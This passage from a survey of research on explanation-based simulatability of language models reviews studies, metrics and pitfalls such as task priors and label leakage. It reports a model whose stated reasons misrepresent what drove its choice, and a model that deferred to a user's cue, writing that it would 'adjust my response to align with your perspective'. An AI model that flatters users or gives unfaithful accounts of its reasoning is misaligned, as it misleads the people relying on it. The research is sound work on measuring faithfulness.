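Questions with a changed condition were the hardest. For example, GPT-4 had said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up question supposed that the Oscars had been modified to match the pins in size, shape and weight. GPT-4's explanation had mentioned the difference in shape and weight, which no longer applied, and the damage to the Oscars, which still did, but it did not indicate which objection had decided the answer. Participants did worse than guessing on questions of this type, and were right only 36% of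 the time without explanations.

Participants' written reasons show that explanations helped some of them by giving a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. One participant reasoned that because GPT-4 had mentioned a programme of free or reduced-price lunches for eligible pupils, it would say that few pupils are guaranteed a lunch. In other cases, a persuasive detail misled participants. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and workers in more dangerous jobs, one participant inferred how the model would judge police officers and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

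Hong and Roth's participants did much worse than Chen and colleagues' crowdworkers, who were right about 80% of the time on the same dataset, probably mainly because the questions were chosen differently. Chen and colleagues had a model with access to the explanation write the follow-up questions, and left out those for which the explanation implied no answer. Hong and Roth generated theirs from the original question and the answer, without the explanation, and counted every guess. Their result is closer to what people can expect when they have their own question, which the explanation may not cover.

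### When a language model makes the predictions

Hong and Roth also used GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1 as predictors. Explanations seemed to help these models far more than they helped people, raising accuracy by about 31 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1.

Much of this difference comes from the scoring, because the models could decline to guess and the researchers counted that as a wrong answer. In a typical comparison, GPT-4.1 had to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-ups that GPT-4 had written.

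| GPT-4.1's predictions | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions attempted | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 66.0% | 80.9% |
| Correct, out of those attempted | 86.0% | 88.1% |

The overall gain is 15 points, but GPT-4.1's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose by only 2. Unlike people, GPT-4.1 could decline to answer. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its accuracy would have risen from about 78% to 85%. This 7-point gain is still a real benefit, but it is about half the reported one.

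Some of the published figures must also contain errors. In one row for GPT-4.1, the model attempts 52.8% of the questions and gets 56.1% of all questions right, which is impossible if declining counts as wrong. Several rows for questions with replaced key words have the same problem, and this is one of the question types where Hong and Roth reported the largest gains.

People and models agreed less than in 2023. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer as people in 60.1% of cases without explanations and 59.1% with them. The published figures for GPT-4.1 average 56.6% in both phases across the seven question types. If yes and no were equally common, 60% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only 0.2, compared with the 0.486 that Chen and colleagues found for GPT-4. Some of the disagreement could come from cases where the model declined to guess, if these counted as mismatches.

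The two experiments asked for different judgements, which probably explains most of the gap. Chen and colleagues asked what a text implies, and a language model can read a text much as a person does. Hong and Roth's participants forecast what a system would do, using whatever they knew about the world and language models. GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4 better than people did, but it agreed with people less often than GPT-3.5 did. A stronger predictor therefore isn't necessarily a better stand-in for a person. The gains in the rest of this section all come from language models, and people's gains may be larger or smaller.

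### Reasons compared with highlighted text

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a later paper by the same two researchers, compares self-explanations with feature attributions, which identify the parts of an input that most affected the output. A program finds these parts by altering pieces of the text and measuring how the answer changes. The researchers then put the result into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", so that the predictor received ordinary language for both kinds of explanation.

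The experiment used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage. Some questions had no answer in the passage, and the target model could abstain on those. GPT-5-mini predicted the target's answer to the second question, with or without an explanation of the target's answer to the first. The table shows the explanation gain in percentage points, counting only exact matches as correct.

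| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text, rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words only | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Chains of thought helped most, and the top of the ranking was the same with a second predictor, DeepSeek-R1. The influential sentence, presented in a rigid template, helped much more than the model's own justification. Most of the benefit disappeared when another language model rewrote the highlighted text in fluent prose, presumably because the rewrite lost some detail. But in the StrategyQA experiments, chains of thought had no clear advantage over later justifications, so researchers can't assume that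 the best kind of explanation for one task is best for another.

To test what GPT-5-mini learned from the chains of thought, the researchers gave it one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models. About three quarters of the gain therefore did not depend on anything specific to Llama. The reasoning seems mostly to have helped GPT-5-mini work out what the passage says, which any competent model would also do. The remaining quarter is better evidence that the reasoning contains information about Llama.

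### A large positive result

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case so far for self-explanations. Using about 7,000 pairs of original and changed inputs, they compared how well language models predicted a target model's behavior with and without its explanation. Explanations raised prediction accuracy for every target model, by 3.8 to 10.8 points.

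They also reported a normalised gain, which measures how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (100% − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80.8%, the normalised gain is 10.8/30, or 36%. The reported normalised gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations reduced errors by about a third. This is a net reduction, since an explanation can also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

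The conclusion held when Mayne and colleagues tried other predictor sets, prompts and baselines, and input pairs that differed in more or fewer places. It also held when they used the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. The weakest models gave the least informative explanations, but beyond a modest level of ability, larger models' explanations were not reliably more informative. Making a model reason for longer helped little further.

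### Explaining surprising behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no such benefit a few months later. They wanted to test explanations of odd behaviour that models show in ordinary use, and built a system that finds examples automatically:

1. A target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. Another language model reads the responses and picks out something unexpected.
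3. It edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses and counts how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate model checks whether these experiments support the proposed cause.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for instance as 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" apparently caused the mistake, since Gemma made it only once in 30 responses after the researchers renamed the two values *a* and *b*.

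The predictor reads the conversation and a claim that a particular edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if the change was at most 15. The false claims were also plausible, because each came from an edit that the investigating model had selected to test.

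They then gave the predictors the target model's own explanation of its behaviour along with the conversation. The targets were Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, and the five predictors ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The predictors did no better with the explanation than with the conversation alone for either target.

A model's explanation can lead people to predict its behavior incorrectly. In one example, a user asked a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Someone who believed the stated reason would have predicted that the order made no difference.

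### Why the two results differ

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the tasks. Mayne and colleagues studied decisions about structured records, while Karvonen and colleagues studied unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks differ in several ways, and neither experiment separates the effects of those differences.

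One difference is the format of the input. A record has a fixed set of entries, so an explanation that names the two or three behind a decision will often cover the entry that changes. Far more can change in a long conversation, so a correct explanation may still not mention what was edited.

The selection of surprising behaviour may matter more. When a model has misread a function, its explanation will normally justify the wrong range. Its explanation of an ordinary decision is more likely to match what it does, because models often behave as sensible reasons would predict. Karvonen and colleagues selected unexpected behaviour, so they probably selected cases in which the model did not behave that way.

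*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It used multiple-choice questions, which are much more structured than conversations, but chose follow-ups on which the target model and the predictor disagreed about the right answer. Before any special training, the target's reasoning raised the predictor's accuracy by only 1.5 points on two of the datasets. Structured tasks therefore do not guarantee a large gain when the target's behaviour surprises the predictor. A direct test could use Mayne and colleagues' records but include only decisions that surprised the predictor.

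The target model's size is a less likely cause. Small models give less informative explanations, which might account for Qwen3-8B's result, but a model with 397 billion parameters did no better.

It is also possible that little could have helped in Karvonen and colleagues' test. They gave Opus 4.8 access to three tools that describe a model's activations, including sparse autoencoder features with labels, and none improved its predictions. The tools' output usually included both the edited concept and the behaviour, but hardly ever a connection between them. For one tool, the output explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the true claims. Without tools, Opus 4.8 gave a true claim about Qwen3-8B a higher probability than a false one about 81% of the time, which left room for improvement. But some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit, and nobody knows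 how many. A failure to improve predictions here is therefore weaker evidence against an explanation than it would be in a test where some other explanation had succeeded.

### Rewarding explanations that predict

If explanations don't help people predict a model, developers could train it to give better ones. Hase and Potts reward a chain of thought when it allows a predictor to foresee what the model does on a different input. In the main version of their method, the two inputs are the same question with and without a misleading cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. Training repeats the following steps:

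1. The target model reasons about both versions and answers them.
2. A predictor reads the reasoning for the version with the cue and predicts the answer without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the target model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the predictor succeeds.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely.

The reward discourages the model from hiding the cue's influence, but not from following the cue. In one example, a user asked whether it was immoral to eat the doughnut their husband had been saving, and added that they thought the answer was no. gpt-oss-120b answered no both before and after training. After training, it first concluded in its reasoning that the answer should be yes, then wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". A reader can now predict that the model would have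 answered yes without the user's remark.

The improvement was large. Hase and Potts measured how well a predictor could tell whether the cue had changed the answer, using

score = √(share of real influence detected × share of non-influence recognised)

This score rose by about 35 points. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the predictor detected 12% of cases of influence before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. The training also worked for cues that were new to the model, but much less well for cues against an answer. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% with cues in favor of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% with cues against one.

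On ordinary follow-up questions without cues, prediction accuracy improved by only about 2 points. On two of four datasets, the explanation gain rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. On the other two, predictions improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict without seeing its reasoning. A developer who looked only at the final accuracy could therefore mistake a more consistent model for a better explained one. The benefits of training did not transfer between questions with cues and ordinary follow-ups in either direction. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Hase and Potts found no improvement for ordinary follow-ups, which fits Limpijankit and colleagues' suggestion about skills and knowledge.

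Karvonen and colleagues tried to train the target model to give broader explanations, using their investigations as examples. The model learned to answer questions about why it had behaved in a certain way by writing a report that listed the likely causes, the edits that would test them and the resulting rates. These reports helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The model ran no experiments before writing them, so its confident, specific predictions were often wrong. Weak predictors had little accuracy to lose by relying on the reports, but strong ones could already predict well from the conversation and sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The same explanation can therefore have a positive or negative gain depending on the predictor. Nobody has tested these reports with people, so we don't know whether people would resemble the weak predictors or the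 strong ones.

Narrower training was more successful. Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a specific edit would change their behaviour. Both Qwen models then did about as well as Opus 4.8, even on conversations from a source they had not trained on. However, Qwen3-8B predicted its own behaviour no better than a Llama model trained on the same facts about Qwen did, and Llama had no advantage in predicting itself either. Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with this pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such advantages may be fragile, or may appear only after more training when the questions are this varied. The models in their experiment seem to have learned about their behaviour from examples, as an outsider could.

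### Naming the smallest change

Predictors in all these tests receive the changed input. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of counterfactual simulation, the predictor instead had to say what change to the input would change the model's output. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave this task to the models themselves. They asked each model to edit an input so that its own answer would be different, then gave it the edited input to check whether the answer changed.

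Models usually found an edit that changed the answer, but it was far larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would change the answer, models usually made one that was too small to change it.

The toy network shows why both mistakes matter for prediction. With *a* = 2, it answers yes until *b* reaches about 2.67. Suppose *b* is 1 and someone asks how far it must rise to produce a no. The answer "to 10" is true, but the person still has to guess the output for values between 1 and 10. The answer "to 2" sounds more informative, but anyone who relies on it will wrongly expect a no for values between 2 and 2.67. An explanation that gave the boundary accurately would be far more useful than either, but the models could not reliably give one even for their own answers.

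## Telling predictability apart from accuracy

Most target models in these tests are right most of the time, and so are many of the predictors. A predictor who ignores the target model and just answers the question will therefore often give the same output. A task prior is what a predictor already knows about the right answers, independent of the target model. A predictor with a strong task prior can score high without knowing anything about how the target model works.

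### How often two good answers agree

Suppose a predictor answers a share *h* of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the target model a share *a*. If they make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)

If the person and the target model are each right 90% of the time, they agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of questions. The table compares ordinary questions with a balanced test like Hase and Bansal's, where the target model is right on exactly half the questions.

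| Predictor right | Target model right | Agreement on ordinary questions | Agreement on a balanced test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 60% | 58% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 50% |
| 90% | 99% | 89% | 50% |
| 70% | 90% | 66% | 50% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 50% |

On ordinary questions, a more accurate model looks more predictable. Raising a model's accuracy from 60% to 99% would increase this predictor's score by 31 points without making the model any easier to understand.

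The same effect can create an explanation gain. If explanations teach the predictor about the subject and raise *h* from 70% to 90%, agreement rises from 66% to 82%. The score with explanations is then 16 points higher than the score without them, although the predictor has learned nothing specific to the target model. On a balanced test, the gain would be zero.

These figures assume the mistakes are independent, but in practice they often overlap because some questions are hard for everyone. When both are right 90% of the time, agreement can range from 80%, if they never make the same mistake, to 100%, if they always do. On a balanced test, knowing the right answers doesn't help, but making the same mistakes as the target model still does.

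### A test that people passed without help

Fel and colleagues ran into this problem while preparing their test of feature visualisations. Participants chose which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would activate a unit more. In a pilot with 42 people, those who saw no visualisations were right in 83% of trials.

The researchers placed one square where it reduced the unit's activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. The second square often landed on the background, so a person could choose correctly just by guessing that covering the main object would matter more.

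An explanation can't help much when the baseline is this high. The benefit of MACO images in the main study would take people from 60% to 79%, but only from 83% to 92%.

For the main study, Fel and colleagues moved the second square onto a different object in the photograph or another part of the same object. This made the test more sensitive, but it also required people to know which object or part mattered to the unit. They got no credit for knowing that objects matter more than backgrounds, although that is true and probably useful.

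### Predicting from the class names alone

Language models bring strong task priors to any familiar subject. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used them as predictors to compare concept-based explanations. These split a target model's activations into directions, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and describe each direction, for instance by the words that activate it most. The test has three phases:

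1. The predictor reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
2. In most versions, it then reads example texts with the target model's outputs, sometimes with the concepts behind each output.
3. It reads new texts, with no explanations, and states what the target model would output.

The score is the share of outputs the predictor gets right. The researchers withheld explanations in the last phase because an explanation of an output can reveal that output. As baselines, they also ran versions with no explanations in any phase. With GPT-4o-mini as the predictor, they covered 24,560 combinations of dataset, model, method and other settings for about $7, far more than anyone could test with people.

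When the predictor could see the real class names, such as "surgeon", explanations made no detectable difference. The researchers suspected that the predictor, GPT-4o-mini, was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) investigated that suspicion in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used four newer predictors and six datasets, including film reviews, short biographies labelled by occupation, and online comments labelled by emotion. They also tested two other kinds of explanation: weighted lists of influential words, and reasons written by a language model. As in the original experiments, they chose texts so that the target model was right on half of them.

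In the simplest version, the predictor received only the task description and the class names, with no explanations and no examples of the target model's behaviour, yet it scored above 0.7 on several datasets. A predictor that always gave the correct label would be expected to score only 0.5. To reach 0.7, a predictor that matched every correct output would also have to match at least 40% of the target model's errors, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

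The likely reason is that the two models make some of the same mistakes. If an angry-sounding comment is labeled "annoyance", both may well answer "anger". Some labels may also be wrong, in which case the models agree because both are right.

IMDB film reviews gave a different result. Given only the class names, every predictor matched the correct label more than 90% of the time but agreed with the target model in only about half of cases (45% to 53% across all versions of the prompt). The formula gives this result for a predictor that solves the task and shares few of the target model's mistakes.

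### Small gains and what they mean

For three of the four predictors, concept explanations generally raised scores by one to three points over the matching baseline. Word lists produced a significant gain for only one of these three, Qwen-3.5-9B, and written reasons produced no significant gain for any of them. The fourth and weakest predictor, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with every kind of explanation, significantly so in four of five comparisons. A researcher who had used only Llama would have concluded that explanations make predictions worse.

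Poché and colleagues propose that the predictors mostly solve the task and adjust their answers only slightly in response to explanations. As evidence, they report that different versions of the prompt led to the same answer in 77% to 90% of cases. Telling the predictor to reproduce another classifier's output, even where the predictor would disagree, generally lowered the score.

Poché and colleagues also compared two methods on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. For dentists, one method's main concept was "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", which counted in favour of the class. The other's was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor", which counted against it. Both methods scored 0.712 on average. They treat the second description as the poorer one, but it could be more useful, because few people would guess that academic words make the target model less likely to answer "dentist", while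 the link between teeth and dentists is obvious. If so, the equal scores are even better evidence that the predictor made little use of what it read.

The researchers acknowledge that these results don't prove the predictors ignored the explanations. The explanations may instead have contained little that would help with new texts. The clearest gains came on easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the predictors had a lower baseline without explanations. This fits the idea that task priors dominate when a task is easy, but a low baseline also leaves more room for improvement.

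The predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger predictors might use explanations better. Mayne and colleagues found gains of up to 10.8 points from self-explanations, which suggests that language models can benefit from explanations in other settings.

### Hiding the class names

The original ConSim experiments countered task priors by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that a predictor could no longer answer "surgeon" just because a biography described one. With these labels, explanations produced a clear gain.

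In the later experiments, the predictor could also get a high score by working out what the hidden labels meant. If the explanation links Class_0 to words about surgery, the predictor can infer that Class_0 means "surgeon" and go back to classifying the texts itself. To test how much this alone could raise the score, Poché and colleagues added an "explanation" in which each concept was just the name of a class. It revealed the meaning of each hidden label but contained no information about how the target model worked.

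The average score with this baseline was 0.138 higher than with no explanation and 0.022 higher than with the best real method, a sparse autoencoder. When the class names were visible, it was only 0.002 higher than with no explanation, a difference consistent with chance.

The autoencoder's gain was therefore about 0.116 when class names were hidden, several times its gain when they were visible. Revealing the labels would be enough to produce a gain this large, but the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from that. Hiding class names in the explanations too would not solve the problem, because a word like "dentistry" is as informative as "dentist".

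Balancing the test probably made these hints more valuable. The example texts came from the same balanced selection, so about half of the outputs shown were wrong. When the task is to sort reviews into positive and negative, outputs that are wrong half the time give hardly any clue which hidden label means "positive". Researchers could avoid this by drawing the examples from ordinary texts and balancing only the test questions.

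### When the explanation gives away the answer

Revealing hidden labels is one form of label leakage, in which an explanation reveals the target model's answer but not how the model reached it. The more familiar form occurs when the predictor sees an explanation of the output it has to predict. In one example, a model had to say where John found his old water hose, given that the hose was near his car. It gave the explanation "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses". This is false and describes no plausible reasoning, but it makes the model's answer obvious.

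The example comes from Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, who designed a score to control for such cases. They calculate it as follows:

1. Train a language model to predict the target model's outputs. During training, sometimes hide the input and sometimes the explanation, so that the predictor learns to work with either.
2. For each test case, have it predict the output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both.
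3. Classify the explanation as leaking if the explanation alone led to a correct prediction.
4. In each group, leaking and non-leaking, subtract the accuracy with the input alone from the accuracy with both.
5. Average the two results, giving each group equal weight.

As a formula,

LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Here is an invented example with 100 explanations.

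| Group | Explanations | Correct from input alone | Correct from both | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | 25 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 72 | 90 | 18 points |

The ordinary explanation gain is 18 points, but the leakage-adjusted score is (25 − 10)/2 = 7.5 points. The adjustment gives more weight to the 20 explanations that did not reveal the answer, and these made the predictions worse.

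Hase and colleagues applied the score to the tasks of judging whether one sentence follows from another and answering common-sense questions. They compared human-written explanations with those from four types of model. The table gives the predictor's accuracy when given both the input and the explanation, followed by the adjusted score in points.

| Source of explanation | Sentence pairs: accuracy | Score | Common sense: accuracy | Score |
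| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| Model, without using its answer | 93.7% | −15.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 |
| Model, justifying its answer | 99.97% | 4.3 | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Model, explaining before it answers | 93.9% | 0.6 | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| Model, explaining every option before choosing | 99.8% | 6.7 | 88.5% | 10.3 |

Accuracy can be misleading. In the second row, the predictor was right on 94% of sentence pairs, yet the non-leaking explanations tended to lead it to the wrong answer.

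Leakage does not make an explanation bad. By the same measure, about 85% of explanations written by people leaked the answer on the common-sense questions, and about 97% did on the sentence pairs. It is hard to give a good reason for an answer without revealing the answer. People also seem to like leakage, since crowdworkers' ratings correlated more closely with it than with overall prediction accuracy, and hardly at all with the adjusted score.

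### How far the adjustment works

The adjusted score reduces the influence of leakage but does not remove it. Suppose someone replaced the 80 leaking explanations in the invented example with a bare statement of the answer, and the other 20 with text that had no effect. The gains would be 25 points and 0, which average to 12.5. The score would be higher than the original 7.5, although the new explanations contain no information about how the target model works. The gain for non-leaking explanations is better evidence, so researchers should report it separately.

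That group can be very small. If 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half the score, so each counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. This is partly why the scores can be unstable. When Hase and colleagues trained their models from three random starting points, the score was −15.8 for one and −5.6 and −4.7 for the others. With a different predictor, the score for people's explanations of sentence pairs changed from 4.3 to −1.1. If every explanation leaks, the score cannot be calculated.

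Deciding whether an explanation leaks the answer is also difficult. Three of the researchers took the predictor's role on 600 cases. Of the 214 explanations that the language model had classified as non-leaking, 87 (41%) gave away the answer to a person. The correlation between people and the language model was 0.53 for leakage and 0.29 for the effect of individual explanations. In the water-hose example, the explanation helped the language model, but the person could already guess "garage" from the question.

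Some researchers consider the adjustment unnecessary when an explanation only highlights parts of the input. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) trained one predictor with highlights and another without, and subtracted the second predictor's score from the first's. They also gave the first predictor highlights for the test inputs, arguing that highlights contain no additional information.

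The choice of highlighted words can reveal the model's output, even though every word is already in the input. If a review contains both "funny" and "dull", highlighting "funny" suggests that the model rated it as positive. Sun and colleagues found that highlighting pairs of phrases helped their predictors most. They highlighted equal numbers of words for each method, but the phrase pairs may still have revealed more of the answers.

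ConSim's approach is safer because the predictor sees explanations only for earlier examples, so none of them can directly reveal the output for a new input. But this tests only what carries over from one input to another. An explanation might describe a single decision perfectly and still not help to predict the next one.

### Choosing better questions

A balanced test is the most direct protection against task priors, but its scores can differ greatly from those in ordinary use. Suppose a predictor matches 95% of a model's correct outputs and 30% of its errors. It scores 62.5% on a balanced test. If the model is normally right 90% of the time, the same predictor will match 88.5% of its outputs in ordinary use. Reporting the 95% and the 30% separately lets readers calculate both scores.

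Balancing also requires known right answers and enough model errors. For a model that is right 98% of the time, finding 200 errors takes about 10,000 labelled inputs. When a task has no right answer, researchers can instead select cases that the predictor gets wrong without an explanation, but they must then measure the baseline again. A predictor that tosses a coin will get about half of those cases right on a second attempt, which could look like a 50-point gain from the explanation.

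Any test benefits from subtracting a no-explanation baseline, as Hase and Bansal did, although this requires a second round or a second group of participants. The difference still includes gains that come from teaching participants the subject matter, so the subtraction works best together with a balanced test. Adding a baseline that only leaks labels takes little extra work, and a real explanation should outperform it. A method that doesn't may still be informative, since leaking labels gives the baseline an advantage unrelated to the target model.

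Synthetic tasks, like those of Slack and colleagues, keep people from using any prior knowledge, but they also remove much of what makes explanations useful. A loan applicant can make sense of "the model relies on income" but not "the model relies on *b*". A compromise would be to train a model on familiar material with an unusual rule, for example that any film review mentioning the director counts as positive. People could then understand the words without being able to guess the answers from prior knowledge. However, a planted rule may be much tidier than what a network learns from real data.

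Scoring the change instead of the new output helps most when outputs are numbers. Suppose a model values a flat at £300,000 without a balcony and £312,000 with one. Someone who predicts that the balcony will make no difference is only 4% out on the new value but has missed the entire change. Scoring the change is also closer to Kimura and Tanaka's definition. But changes are often small, so random variation in the model's output can easily hide them.

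For a yes-or-no output, the two scores are identical if the predictor already knows the original output, because predicting "no" after a "yes" is the same as predicting a change. The choice of edits then matters more than the choice of score. If an edit changes the right answer, someone who knows the subject can expect an accurate model to change its output too. If the edit doesn't change the right answer, as with Hase and Potts's misleading cues, knowledge of the subject suggests that the output will stay the same. When half of such edits change the output, a predictor who relies on that knowledge will be right only half the time. But such a test is limited to cases where the model changes its answer without good reason, which may be a small part of its behaviour.

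### Whether shared knowledge should count

Predicting a model from knowledge of the subject still counts as prediction, since neither Hase and Bansal's definition nor Kimura and Tanaka's restricts how a person makes the prediction. Someone deciding whether to use a translation program may only need to know that it will handle ordinary sentences as a competent translator would. For that purpose, 82% agreement is useful whatever its source, and removing task priors from the test would understate how well the person can predict the program.

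This is a good reason to report ordinary accuracy alongside the stricter scores. But that accuracy isn't evidence for an explanation, because the person would have agreed with the model just as often without the explanation.

Knowledge that a person shares with a model is least useful for predicting the model when it is wrong. If both answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly and make independent mistakes, they agree on 82% of the questions, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. The person therefore predicts only one in ten of the model's errors, and only by making the same mistake. If they made all their mistakes on the same questions, they would agree 100% of the time, but the person would never notice that the model was wrong.

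## Telling predictability apart from simplicity

Changing the −4 in the toy network to +4 makes the score 3*h* + 4. Because *h* is never negative, the score never falls below 4, and the network answers yes to every input. Anyone who knows this can predict its answer perfectly, however *a* and *b* change. But the rule "always yes" doesn't explain how the network uses its inputs. The network still calculates *h*, and its score still varies.

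With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, *h* is 3 and the score is 13. If the weight 3 is changed to −3, the score drops to −5 and the answer becomes no, which someone who knew only the rule would not have predicted. A program that only prints "yes" would give the same answers as the original network, and the rule describes that program completely. A test that changes only the inputs can't distinguish the program from the network.

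In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues describe a real model close to this limit. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, almost always picked the same one of two possible answers. The predictors saw its answer to one question and predicted its answer to a similar one, so repeating the answer they had seen should usually have worked. Yet they were right only 65.7% of the time without the model's explanation and 69.5% with it. With explanations, they predicted this model less accurately than any of the other 17.

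One likely reason is that the predictors expected too many changes. Across all the target models, when an answer stayed the same, the five predictors wrongly forecast a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations and 12% to 20% with them. So someone can predict a constant model perfectly only if they know it is constant. Explanations may also help partly by making predictors less inclined to expect a change. Researchers could check this by telling a control group of predictors only how often the target model changes its answer.

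### Three kinds of simplicity

People may call a model simple because it needs few operations to produce an output, because its output rarely changes, or because it has a familiar form, such as a flow chart or a straight line. Each of these properties can make a model easier to predict, but a model may have only some of them.

Checking whether a whole number is odd takes only one operation, and people can predict the answer perfectly even though it changes every time the number goes up by 1. The toy network with +4 needs as many operations as the original, but its answer is the same for all inputs. The form of a problem can also vary while everything else stays the same. For example, most people would find it easier to multiply 12 by 15 than XII by XV.

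If people predict one network better than another, any of these differences could be responsible. Each needs its own check.

### When the output rarely changes

If only 5% of perturbations alter a model's output, a person who always answers "no change" is right 95% of the time. A skill score measures how far a predictor improves on that strategy:

*S* = (*A* − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

*A* is the predictor's accuracy and *A*₀ is the baseline accuracy of always answering "no change". A perfect predictor scores 1, and one who only matches that baseline scores 0. The table shows an invented example with two models.

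| | Rarely changing model | Often changing model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbations that alter the output | 5% | 50% |
| Accuracy of "no change" (*A*₀) | 95% | 50% |
| Person's accuracy (*A*) | 96% | 80% |
| Skill score (*S*) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The person predicts the rarely changing model with higher accuracy but the often changing model with more skill. Out of 1,000 perturbations of the rarely changing model, they make 40 mistakes, while always predicting "no change" would produce 50. For the often changing model, they make 200 mistakes instead of 500.

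The normalised gain that Mayne and colleagues used for explanations has the same form, with the predictor's accuracy without an explanation in place of *A*₀. They warn that it becomes noisy when the denominator is small, and the skill score has the same problem. In a test with 200 perturbations of which 2 alter the output, one extra mistake lowers the score by 0.5. For a constant model, a perfect predictor's score is 0/0, which is reasonable because a test in which the output never changes can't show whether someone can predict changes.

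Other statistics also fail for nearly constant models. *Compared to What?* (2026) examines how to tell whether changing a prompt really affects a language model. In simulations based on a case with 99 positive answers out of 100, two common measures of association, mutual information and phi, failed to detect an effect, however large. Two measures of the difference between probability distributions kept their full sensitivity. For such a model, researchers could therefore ask people to predict a score or probability instead of an answer. In the toy network with +4, raising *b* from 1 to 3 leaves the answer at yes but lowers the score from 13 to 7, which gives people a change to predict.

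"No change" is the wrong baseline when most perturbations alter the output. If 80% of them do, a person who always answers "change" scores (0.8 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.75 against that baseline without distinguishing one perturbation from another. For yes-or-no outputs, the baseline should be whichever constant answer is right more often.

Even with the right baseline, the skill score depends on how often the output changes. Suppose a person recognises 80% of the perturbations that change the output and 80% of those that don't. They are right 80% of the time for both models in the table, but their skill score is 0.6 for the often changing model and −3 for the rarely changing one. They could raise the −3 by answering "change" less often, but the formula alone does not make the two models' scores comparable.

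It is safer to choose test cases so that the output changes equally often for every model, as Slack and colleagues did. Their participants were 54% accurate on neural networks, which corresponds to a skill score of only 0.07. Karvonen and colleagues similarly used up to two edits that changed the behaviour and up to two that didn't in each investigation.

Measured predictability also depends on which changes researchers include. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out unstable behaviour, such as a story's main character changing from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a minor rewording, because they did not expect anyone to predict it from what people can currently say about a model. This makes sense in a test of explanations, and their main conclusions were the same without the filters. But in a rating of the model itself, leaving out these cases would make an erratic model look more predictable than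 it is.

### Counting operations

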